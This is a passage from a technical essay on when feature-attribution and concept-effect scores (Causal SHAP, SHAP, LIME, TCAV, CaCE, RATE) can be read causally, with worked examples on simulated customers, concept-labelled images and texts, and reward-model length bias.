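*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to learn the graph with the PC algorithm, which begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link when the two variables are independent given some of the others, then works out the direction of as many arrows as it can. Ng and colleagues assume no hidden variables. Even then, tests of independence cannot distinguish the chain from the fork, because the two features are correlated in both. Stronger assumptions sometimes make it possible to distinguish them. Martin and Haufe's random models, for example, were linear with noise that was not normally distributed, and in such models the direction of an arrow can be inferred from the data.

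For arrows that remain undecided, a second algorithm lists the effects under each possible graph, and Causal SHAP uses their mean. In the example with α = 0.8, the effect of X₁ on X₂ is 0.8 in the chain and 0 in the fork, so the mean of 0.4 is wrong for both. Reporting the scores under both graphs would be more informative.

Causal SHAP then multiplies each feature's contribution by that feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome and rescales the results so that they add up to the original total. This rescaling can reverse the signs. In one simulation by Ng and colleagues, the risk of lung cancer is 2 × smoking + 1.2 × stress + noise. For a model that has learned this formula and a person whose smoking is one unit above average and whose stress is two units below, the contributions are 2 and −2.4, which add up to −0.4. Multiplying them by the shares, 0.625 and 0.375, gives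 1.25 and −0.9, which add up to +0.35. To restore the total of −0.4, the rescaling multiplies both by about −1.14, so heavy smoking gets −1.43 and low stress gets +1.03.

The same simulation includes coffee drinking, which smoking and stress influence but which has no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave it a score of zero and Kernel SHAP gave it 1.95. Kernel SHAP's marginal score is zero for any feature that doesn't affect the model's output, so the trained model's output must have depended on coffee. Causal SHAP's zero therefore matches coffee's lack of effect on cancer but misstates its effect on the model's output. Ng and colleagues counted the zero as a success because their "ground truth" was a set of SHAP scores computed without coffee.

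The real data had no ground truth, so the methods were compared with an insertion test, which adds features from the highest score to the lowest and measures how well the model predicts at each step. On data about irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP had an average AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates two classes) of 0.8594. Frye and colleagues' conditional method, which uses no graph, had 0.8589 and was slightly better on the two other measures. On data about colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP had 0.6271 and Kernel SHAP had 0.6263. Both differences are much smaller than the standard deviations across the five runs, which were about 0.02.

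A large lead would not have shown that the scores were causally correct either. An insertion test gives a high score to a ranking that puts the most predictive features first, and a symptom may predict a disease better than any of its causes. The score depends on the model, the data and the ranking, but not on the causal graph. The two hospitals have the same data and the same model, so any ranking of treatment and Z gets the same insertion score in both. The correct causal scores for the treated patient with Z = 1, however, are 0.07 and 0.28 in the first hospital and 0.175 each in the second.

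## Feature scores checked against known effects

Researchers can check a causal score against the right answer in simulated data, but not in real data. They can set one variable, rerun the equations that generated the data and see how the outcome changes. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues did this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (2021) for an imaginary company that wants to know which customers will renew their subscriptions. They simulated 10,000 customers and trained XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, to predict renewal from eight features. Then they compared each feature's SHAP values with the effect of setting that feature in the simulation.

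### How the simulated customers behave

Each customer renews with probability 1/(1 + e^(−7s)), where

s = 0.18·need + 0.08·usage + 0.1·economy + 0.05·discount + 0.005·calls + 0.015·interactions + 0.1/(upgrade/4 + 0.25) − 0.0025·bugs − 0.4 + noise.

Need is how much customers feel they need the product, and usage is the share of days on which they use it. Calls are sales calls, upgrade is the time since the last product upgrade, and bugs are the ones the customer runs into. The company doesn't record need or bugs, so they aren't inputs to the model. The inputs include two features that have no effect on renewal: spending on advertising to the customer and the number of bugs the customer reports.

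The remaining equations create the correlations:

- Need is 0.1 × calls, plus standard normal noise.
- Interactions equal calls plus a random number of extra contacts, 0.2 on average.
- Usage tends to be higher when need is higher.
- Discounts range from 0 to 50% and tend to be larger when need is lower.
- Ad spend is between 0.90 and 0.99 times usage. It is higher by 1 if the last upgrade was less than two time units ago, and by another 1 if it was less than one unit ago.
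- Customers who use the product more run into more bugs, and those with a higher need report a larger share of them.

Economy, calls and upgrade are purely random. Dillon and colleagues discuss five of the features in detail.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, close to the true effect |
| Ad spend | None | Positive |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but too small |
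| Discount | Slightly positive | Negative |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive |

The three features with the highest average scores were discount, ad spend and bugs reported. A manager who used the ranking to decide what to change would have started with two features that have no causal effect and one whose score has the wrong sign.

### Errors that a better fit would remove

The score for the economy is right because the economy is independent of everything else that affects renewal, recorded or not. No confounder can distort its score, and the model has no other feature to use in its place. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is uncommon outside experiments.

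Ad spend has two confounders, usage and the time since the last upgrade, and both are inputs to the model. Once they are known, ad spend adds no information about renewal, so the true regression function has zero slope in ad spend. In a model that had learned this function, ad spend would have a marginal Shapley value of zero.

XGBoost had not learned it, because regularisation favours simple models and ad spend summarises two real causes. Ad spend exceeds 1 only within two time units of an upgrade, when the upgrade adds between 0.13 and 0.4 to s, compared with at most 0.13 later. Ad spend closely follows usage when it is below 1. A tree that splits on ad spend can therefore capture some of both effects.

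Sales calls lose credit to features they influence. An extra call adds 0.005 to s directly and 0.015 through interactions. Dillon and colleagues attribute the low score to interactions, which they say received most of the effect. But in their equations a call also raises need by 0.1, which adds 0.018 to s, more than either of the other routes. The model can't hold need fixed, but discounts, usage and bug reports all carry some information about it, so they can receive part of this credit too.

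Even a perfectly fitted model would not give sales calls their total effect of about 0.038, because it would still hold interactions fixed. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values agreed better with the true effect. Removing the other features helps here because nothing in the simulation influences the number of calls, so there is no confounding to adjust for.

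### Errors that a better fit would keep

The negative score for discounts has a different cause. Salespeople give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers are less likely to renew. In the equations, raising the discount by 10 percentage points adds 0.005 to s. But in a linear fit, customers whose discount is 10 points larger have a need about 0.65 lower, which subtracts about 0.12 from s, so the bias is more than 20 times as large as the effect. Usage and bug reports give the model some information about need, but far too little to remove this bias.

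Bug reports get a positive score for a similar reason. Running into a bug lowers s by 0.0025, and reporting it has no further effect. Customers who report many bugs tend to use the product a lot and to need it. One extra unit of need raises s by 0.18, which is 72 times as much as one bug lowers it, and the average customer runs into only about one bug.

Need also confounds usage, which Dillon and colleagues do not discuss. A linear fit of need on usage implies a bias about three times as large as usage's own effect. Here the result has the right sign, so it would not look suspicious.

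Dillon and colleagues point out that a finance department can still safely use these associations to forecast revenue, as long as customers keep behaving the same way.

### What double machine learning repairs

Dillon and colleagues next applied double machine learning, which compares the part of a feature that the other features can't predict with the part of the outcome that they can't predict. They found no evidence that ad spend had an effect (P = 0.85). The adjustment is valid even though need is unrecorded, because need affects ad spend only through usage, and holding usage fixed blocks that path.

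Advertising has no effect in this simulation because the equation gives ad spend a coefficient of zero. The high P-value alone would be weak evidence of this. Among customers with the same usage and upgrade date, ad spend varies only between 0.90 and 0.99 times usage, so the data contain little information about its separate effect.

For discounts, the same method gave a large negative estimate even when it controlled for all the other recorded features, because need was not recorded. Dillon and colleagues conclude that the company would have to randomise discounts, or find something that partly randomises them. For features that a company can't assign directly, they suggest random nudges, such as an email encouraging some customers to try a new product feature.

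They also advise analysts who are unsure about a feature to control for it. They reason that an unnecessary control tends to hide or split a real effect, while a missing control tends to produce a false one. The advice is reasonable for their simulation but unsafe as a general rule, because controlling for a collider, such as blood glucose in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, creates a false association.

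### How often researchers read scores as facts about the data

Dillon and colleagues chose equations that would produce these errors, so their example can't show how common the errors are. A revision of *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which covers papers up to January 2026, provides evidence on how often business researchers make this kind of inference and how often it would be right.

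The researchers reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs around a single case. Of these papers, 42.5% presented scores as facts about the real outcome, for example by writing that a feature increases customer churn rather than the predicted probability of churn. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

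Not all of these papers made causal claims. The researchers also counted statements that a feature is "associated with" the real outcome, which can be true of a confounded feature. And they stopped their general search once they had 150 suitable papers, so the percentages describe a sample and may not hold for the whole literature. (The rule for the strictest label is also unclear. It requires a severity rating of 4, but the printed scale ends at 3.)

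### Direction and strength in 81 simulated data sets

To find out how often such conclusions would be right, the researchers simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each, with 10, 20 or 30 features. In each, an index added up the features with random coefficients, along with zero, five or ten squared terms and zero, five or ten products of two features. The outcome was 1 if the index plus a little noise was above zero. For each data set, they tried several types of model, kept the one that predicted best, and measured two things.

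Direction alignment is the share of checks in which a feature's SHAP value moves in the same direction as the true outcome. In each check, the researchers raise or lower that feature by up to three standard deviations and keep the others fixed. When the true change is negligible, the check succeeds only if the SHAP value stays nearly the same. For LIME, they change the feature much less and use the sign of its coefficient instead of the change in SHAP value.

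Strength alignment is the correlation between two rankings of the features. The researchers rank the features by their average absolute score, first in the fitted model and then with the true equations in place of the model. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Both measures were high on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but scores were much lower on some data sets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which for direction is about what guessing the sign would achieve. In a separate demonstration with invented app users, SHAP ranked peer influence first, although its true coefficient on standardised features was 0.8 and the coefficient for privacy concerns was −2.0.

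These tests are easier than the subscription example in that the data include everything that affects the outcome except the noise, so there is no unmeasured confounding. The errors come from the fitted models and the explanation methods.

The "true direction" is that of a direct effect, with the other features held fixed, and can differ from the direction of the total effect. By this standard, the correct slope for sales calls in the subscription example would be 0.005, not 0.038. In real data, even a score that matched the true regression slope would be causal only if the other features formed a valid adjustment set.

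### Accuracy, correlation and complexity

More accurate models had better explanations. When the researchers trained models of varying quality on the same data, each 5-point rise in accuracy was associated with a rise of 0.104 in SHAP's direction alignment. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good explanations. It is necessary in their simulations because the outcome contains almost no noise, so an inaccurate model must have missed part of the true relationship. With a noisier outcome, a model can predict poorly without having missed anything. For example, if a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.50 to 0.55, a perfect model will have exactly the right slope but predict individual recoveries little better than a coin toss.

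Correlation between features reduced alignment, while the number of features changed it by less than 1%. The three levels of correlation were 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the second feature is an exact copy of the first, so their effects cannot be separated using the data. The design probably understates the problem of correlation, because only one pair of features in each data set was correlated, whereas most features in the subscription data are related to at least one other.

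Like correlation, additional squared terms and products reduced alignment. The researchers attribute this to the Rashomon effect, in which complicated relationships allow many models to predict equally well but use the features differently. For each data set they collected the ten best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. On average, a feature's rank varied across the ten models by about a tenth of the number of features. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

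Products of features cause another problem, which would remain even if the model were perfect and the features independent. Take

f = x₁ + x₁x₂,

where both features are independent standard normal variables. The true slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ averages what it adds when it comes first, which is x₁, and what it adds when it comes second, which is x₁ + x₁x₂. The result is x₁ + ½x₁x₂, whose slope is 1 + ½x₂. When x₂ lies between −2 and −1, the true slope is negative but the Shapley value still rises with x₁. About 14% of cases are in that range, so a flawless model would fail the direction test for 14% of cases on this feature.

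Strength alignment avoids this difficulty by comparing SHAP values with SHAP values, but it relies on the assumption that their average size is the right measure of importance. A simulation of cardiovascular risk by Ng and colleagues shows how much the choice of score matters. Their reference score for diet was 0.55. Six Shapley methods gave scores from −0.55 to 2.40, and two had the wrong sign. Their own method, Causal SHAP, came closest, but its score of 0.24 was less than half the reference.

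### Attempts to improve the scores

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* tested several remedies, but none removed the worst failures. Its main text and appendix give conflicting results for some of the smaller effects. Averaging the explanations of ten accurate models improved SHAP's direction alignment according to the main text, but significantly lowered it according to the appendix. The results also conflict on whether averaging repeated runs of LIME improved its direction alignment, though both sections report better strength alignment. Giving SHAP 2,000 background cases instead of 500 made no significant difference.

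A proof in the appendix shows that LIME can recover the coefficients of a linear model if the features are independent and normally distributed, the number of samples is large, and LIME skips its usual step of sorting features into bins. The recovered coefficients include any confounded slopes the model has learned.

Disagreement among accurate models was a more useful warning sign. The researchers measured how similarly the ten models ranked the features and how often they made the same predictions. The table shows how strongly each kind of agreement correlated with alignment across the data sets.

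| Method | Kind of agreement | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature rankings | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Feature rankings | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

If accurate models rank the features differently, an analyst has good reason to distrust any one ranking. Agreement on rankings is much weaker evidence that the signs are right. It also can't reveal unmeasured confounding, because the simulations contain none. In the subscription example, every accurate model is likely to link large discounts with fewer renewals, so ten such models could agree on a negative score and all be wrong about the effect.

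The researchers recommend using explanations to find hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to pick features that might matter for restaurant survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, which are designed for that purpose.

### A change of sign in retail data

Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, followed a similar sequence with real sales data. They work at the American retailer Lowe's and used proprietary figures on product lines from 2019 to 2024. They trained three kinds of tree-based model to predict sales from seven features. Some of the SHAP plots made little business sense. For instance, a worse customer perception seemed to raise predicted sales slightly. The plots had much the same shapes for all three models, although one was considerably more accurate than the others.

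Gupta and Surendran then used double machine learning to estimate how unresponsive sellers affect sales. With only customer perception as a control, the slope was positive, which would mean that ignoring customers increases sales. After they also controlled for underperforming products and out-of-stock items, the slope became negative, which they call the correct sign.

The estimate has the expected sign, but the true effect is unknown because the data are real. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of controls, and there are reasons to doubt the final choice. An unresponsive seller may be slow to restock. Out-of-stock items would then be partly a consequence of unresponsiveness and should not be among the controls. Seasonality, one of the seven features, may affect both sales and how quickly sellers respond, but it was not included as a control.

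The way Gupta and Surendran chose the seven features could also have removed confounders. They started with 64 columns and deleted features one at a time if their correlation with another feature was above 0.3, which makes a predictive model simpler and its SHAP values easier to read. But a confounder influences the feature whose effect it confounds, so the two are often correlated, and the stronger the influence, the more likely the rule is to delete one of them.

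## Effects of concepts in text and images

In the subscription data, confounding mattered only for effects on the outcome, because anyone could overwrite an input and rerun the model. People who explain image and language models often ask about concepts that involve many inputs, such as whether politeness in a letter or a car in a photograph changes the model's output. An analyst cannot overwrite politeness, because it is not a single input. Polite writers choose different words throughout a letter, and may also write more and spell more carefully. The average output for polite letters may therefore differ from the average for rude ones partly because of length and spelling, so confounding matters here even for effects on the output.

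*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. If a classifier recognises bicycles without using the cars, editing the cars out hardly changes its output for "bicycle". Its average output will still be much higher for photographs with cars, because those photographs more often contain bicycles. In the causal graph, the concepts influence the image and the image determines the output. A back-door path runs from the car to whatever makes cars and bicycles occur together, then through the bicycle and the image to the output. Holding the image fixed would block this path, but it would also hold the car fixed. Adjusting for the bicycle would work if no other concept were involved, but Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the confounders of a concept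 in natural images.

### The causal concept effect

Let C₀ be a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), let I be the image, and let g be the process that turns concepts into images. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

The intervention acts on the scene, and the model then runs on the resulting image. The effect depends on g, because pasting the same cut-out car onto every photograph may change the output differently from real cars parked in the street. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

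Goyal and colleagues tested the idea on drawings of a single bar. The network classified the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept was the bar's colour, which they could change without changing anything else. In one data set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour nevertheless did not change the network's prediction, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method for scoring concepts, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

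Comparing average outputs would also have failed. If the two classes are equally common and the network makes no mistakes, the average output for "horizontal" is 0.9 among red bars and 0.1 among green ones, and the difference of 0.8 is entirely bias. Goyal and colleagues report similar errors for other mixtures of colour and class.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Difference in average output | TCAV score | Estimate from generated images |
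|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The network in the last row relies heavily on colour but has the same TCAV score as the network that ignores colour.

The last column shows the method Goyal and colleagues propose for images that nobody can repaint. They train a generative model to draw images with a chosen class and concept, use it to draw pairs that differ only in the concept, and compare the classifier's outputs. A variant that starts from an existing image did worse here, estimating an effect of 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. The generative model learns from the same correlated images as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can rule this out.

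### What TCAV measures

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to answer questions such as how much stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, records the activations in one layer, and then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

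For each zebra image x, with activations a(x), the method computes the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

where h is the part of the network that turns these activations into the logit for "zebra". This is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

The derivative is an intervention on activations, so it correctly describes how the output responds to movement along v. But the direction may be mislabelled, because the classifier learns v from examples in which the concept may occur together with other features. Suppose a layer of the bar network keeps the bar's orientation and discards its colour. A classifier trained to separate red from green in the 90% data can then do no better than label every horizontal bar red, which is right nine times out of ten. The direction it learns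 for "red" is therefore the direction for "horizontal". Moving along it raises the output for "horizontal" for every image, so the score is 1.0.

Goyal and colleagues say only that the correlation probably caused TCAV's error, which could happen even if the network had not discarded colour completely. The score depends only on the signs of the directional derivatives, so a direction that is almost entirely colour but leans slightly towards "horizontal" would also score 1.0. The cut-off at zero also causes statistical problems. *α-TCAV* (2026) calls it overconfident and notes that it can make the variance of the score large.

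Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This removes directions that change from run to run, but not confounding, because a correlation among the concept's own examples is present in every run.

### Directions that mix concepts

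Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, reproduced the problem with drawings of coloured and textured shapes. The network's task was to detect striped triangles. When colours and shapes were independent, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" had high scores too. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That is weak evidence if triangles were also the only red shapes in the test images, because relying on red to identify triangles would then cause no mistakes. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it uses colour.

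They advise analysts to check how similar the vectors for different concepts are, and to test several layers. In one of their networks, the score for "cross" counted as evidence for a class in one layer and against it in the next. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes the mixing of concepts to the usual practice of fitting each vector separately.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact. Without changing the network, they then added the artefact to test images so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The network may respond to an artefact it has never seen, but its reliance on the artefact cannot depend on the choice of test images. Yet the score from a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance. Scores from two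 kinds of concept vector stayed high and fluctuated.

Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, gave the artefact less than 1% throughout the network's last two layers. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the outcome, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. In simulations where they could intervene on each concept, ICON's error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best alternative, where 1 would be complete disagreement. ICON doesn't intervene on anything when it explains a model, so its rule for shared variance is still a guess about which of several correlated concepts matters.

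### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

People can change a concept in a text by rewriting it. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit was meant to change only what the review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, each rated by five people. Subtracting a model's output for the original review from its output for an edited version gives an estimate of an individual causal concept effect.

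The edits also show where a model differs from human readers. When the food went from bad to good, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, and readers' ratings rose by 1.84. For the same change in service, BERT's predicted rating rose by 1.42 stars and readers' ratings by only 0.98.

Abraham and colleagues then asked how well explanation methods could predict the change in output without seeing the edited text. They included a simple baseline. To predict the effect of making the food good, it finds another real review with good food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and takes the difference between the outputs for the two reviews. This baseline was the best method overall, although two others matched it on at least one measure of error. TCAV was among the methods that did worse.

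Matching on the other three aspects adjusts for them, which helps explain the baseline's success. The baseline also had more information than some competitors. It was told which change the editor had made and was given predicted labels for every aspect, while TCAV had neither. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of TCAV's error came from confounding.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with a language model, which they prompted to change one concept and hold the confounders fixed. On the restaurant reviews, its edits predicted effects better than matching did. They also proposed order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. This is a weaker requirement than getting the size of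 an effect right.

Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement if the model's output for them is right on average. One would want to check this assumption when a language model writes the counterfactual texts. Gat and colleagues also prove that an explanation that uses only observed data can fail the requirement. To show this, they add an unobserved confounder that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the observed data the same, as with the two hospitals.

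### Texts generated from a causal model

Human edits are guesses about what the writer would have written. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this by generating the texts from structural causal models. Their three data sets consist of interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each causal model has at least eight concepts. To produce a text, they draw the concepts' values in causal order, choose an author persona and a template, and have GPT-4o write the text from these. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so the same inputs always give the same text.

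Toker and colleagues produce each counterfactual by changing one concept, recomputing everything downstream of it with the same noise, and running GPT-4o again with the same persona and template. If an applicant's gender influences education in the causal model, changing the gender can also change the education in the text. The difference in a model's output between the two texts is therefore a total effect, whereas Goyal and colleagues define the effect with the other concepts held fixed. The total effect is exact for these generated texts, but Toker and colleagues call the counterfactuals "silver" because both the texts and the causal models are artificial.

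They used 3,247 such pairs to compare explanations of five models. The table gives averages for some of the methods. A method that ordered effects at random would have an order-faithfulness of about 0.5.

| How the method predicts the effect | Error (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a similar text, judged by a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
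| Match on predicted concept labels, as in the restaurant baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match with a similar text, judged by general-purpose sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching again performed best, and the language model's edits no longer led as they had on restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models edit short reviews similarly, so the older benchmark partly measured how well a model imitates a human editor. In the new data, a correct counterfactual has to follow equations that the editing model was never shown.

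Matching chooses from candidates that come from the same causal model and the same writer as the correct answers, an advantage it may lack elsewhere. The best method also had a much lower error for DeBERTa (0.16) than for GPT-4o (0.48). DeBERTa and the network that measures similarity for this method were both trained on the task, so they probably respond to similar features of a text.

Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive to demographic concepts than models trained on the data, and suggest that its developers trained it to be. The evidence is mixed. In the job applications, changing the applicant's race shifted GPT-4o's output by 0.417, compared with 0.715 for DeBERTa. But in the interviews about violence, changing race shifted GPT-4o's output by 0.724, more than it shifted any of the other four models' outputs and more than race's true effect on the outcome (0.484).

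### Rewriting a response twice

Developers use reward models to train language models. A reward model scores the quality of a response to a prompt, and this score is called the reward. Training favours responses with high rewards, so developers need to know which concepts in a response affect its reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to estimate the effect of an attribute W, such as a positive tone, on the reward R.

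The naive estimate is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of responses without it. If negative responses also tend to contain more typos, this difference includes the effect of the typos.

A single rewrite compares each response with a version of itself. GPT-4o receives an instruction to reverse the attribute and change nothing else. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimate is

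R(y) − R(rewrite of y without W).

The trouble is that GPT-4o does change other things. It corrects typos, for example, even when nobody asks it to.

RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, to restore the attribute, and discards the original:

R(second rewrite, with W) − R(first rewrite, without W).

GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts, so both have corrected spelling. If a response starts without the attribute W, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The estimate is again the reward for the text with W minus the reward for the text without it. Averaging these estimates over all responses gives the average effect.

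Other researchers use rewrites without this correction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on single rewrites, which it acknowledges are imperfect. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges, treats unintended changes as an error that must be small compared with the intended change.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews had the following rewards.

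| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole data set, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

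The next test measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier, used in place of the reward model. Reber and colleagues repeatedly sampled about 9,000 film reviews, raising the share of long reviews from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and lowering it from 50% to zero among negative ones. They used the same classifier each time, so its response to length should not have changed. The naive estimate rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate was near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout.

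A method that always returned zero would pass both tests. Reber and colleagues also tested helpfulness, which should raise the reward, and made helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate grew with this correlation, while RATE's estimate changed much less. The true effect size is unknown, so the experiment shows that RATE is stable but not that its estimate is right.

### How much of length bias is real

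Researchers widely believe that reward models favour long responses. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) says that reward models often score long responses highly regardless of how helpful they are. Reber and colleagues found that naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's for several leading reward models, and suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. If the long responses in a data set are also more thorough, a model that rewards thoroughness will give them higher scores on average.

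The choice of measure affects judgements about attempts to remove length bias. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier one, FsfairX. The new model greatly reduced the effect of length according to the naive measure, but the improvement was smaller according to RATE. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) still uses naive measurement, judging sensitivity to length from a conditional-mean plot of the average reward of responses in each range of lengths.

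One of the published samples, an answer about solid-state drives, shows both the correction and a possible weakness. The original, a short and untidy list, had a reward of 0.134. The longer rewrite had 0.174, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened had 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.040 with the single rewrite and only 0.010 with the double rewrite, because most of the gain remained after the shortening. But the shortened list still opens with a fuller explanation than the original. RATE treats length as a yes-or-no attribute, so if its "short" versions are often longer than the originals, its estimates will be low partly because the two rewrites differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do. Reber and colleagues point out that even a correct estimate would not show how a language model trained on the reward would behave.

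### When the double rewrite is unbiased

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased, meaning that the mean of its estimates over repeated samples equals the true average effect. They write a response as Y(W, Z, ξ), where Z stands for properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ for those it may change, such as spelling. The theorem requires a bounded reward, independently sampled responses of both kinds, and two further assumptions.

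- Each rewrite replaces ξ with a new random draw from the same distribution, whichever way it changes W.
- The reward is a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), where both parts may also depend on the prompt.

For a response that has the attribute, the difference between the two rewrites is

[R₁(1, Z) + R₂(ξ″)] − [R₁(0, Z) + R₂(ξ′)],

where ξ′ comes from the first rewrite and ξ″ from the second. By the first assumption, R₂(ξ′) and R₂(ξ″) have the same average and cancel. The remainder, R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z), is the effect of the attribute. By the second assumption, it is the same at the response's original ξ as in the rewritten texts. The same argument works for responses without the attribute, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses.

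Some of the published rewrites appear to break the first assumption. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it produced odd phrases such as "frustratingly square". Suppose such phrases appear only in negative rewrites and lower the reward model's score by one point, while tone itself has no effect. RATE would then estimate that a positive tone adds one point. Reber and colleagues checked for such cases by reading samples and avoided data sets in which the attribute often made no sense.

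The assumption also requires the new draw of ξ to be independent of the original ξ, not only of the direction in which the attribute is changed. A rewriter that corrects half of the typos it finds, whichever way it changes the attribute, violates this requirement. A response that has the attribute and eight typos will have four typos after the first rewrite and two after the second. If each typo lowers the score by 0.1 points, the single-rewrite estimate is off by −0.4 and the double-rewrite estimate by +0.2, so the second rewrite halves the error and reverses its sign.

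The second assumption fails if the attribute's effect depends on something that rewriting changes. Suppose a positive tone adds two points to a cleanly written response and nothing to one full of typos. If half of the responses are full of typos, the average effect is one point. GPT-4o corrects the spelling in every rewrite, so RATE compares only clean texts and estimates the effect as two points, however many responses it uses.

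## What it means to call an attribution score unbiased

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased for one particular quantity, the average effect of an attribute on a reward. Without such a quantity, the word has no meaning. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, the estimand is the quantity that the number should equal, and

bias = E[estimate] − estimand.

The expectation is an average over repetitions, so a claim that a score is unbiased also depends on what varies between repetitions. Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets for feature importance: one fitted model, a learning algorithm and the best possible prediction. They do not include a causal effect, and they say that importance does not imply one. Claims that a score is unbiased are usually of three kinds.

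| Kind of claim | Estimand | What varies between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The score of one fitted model | The random choices of the explanation software |
| Regression | A slope or score of the true conditional expectation | The cases in the data, and so the fitted model |
| Causal | The effect of setting X on Y | The cases in the data, and so the fitted model |

### Random subsets in Kernel SHAP

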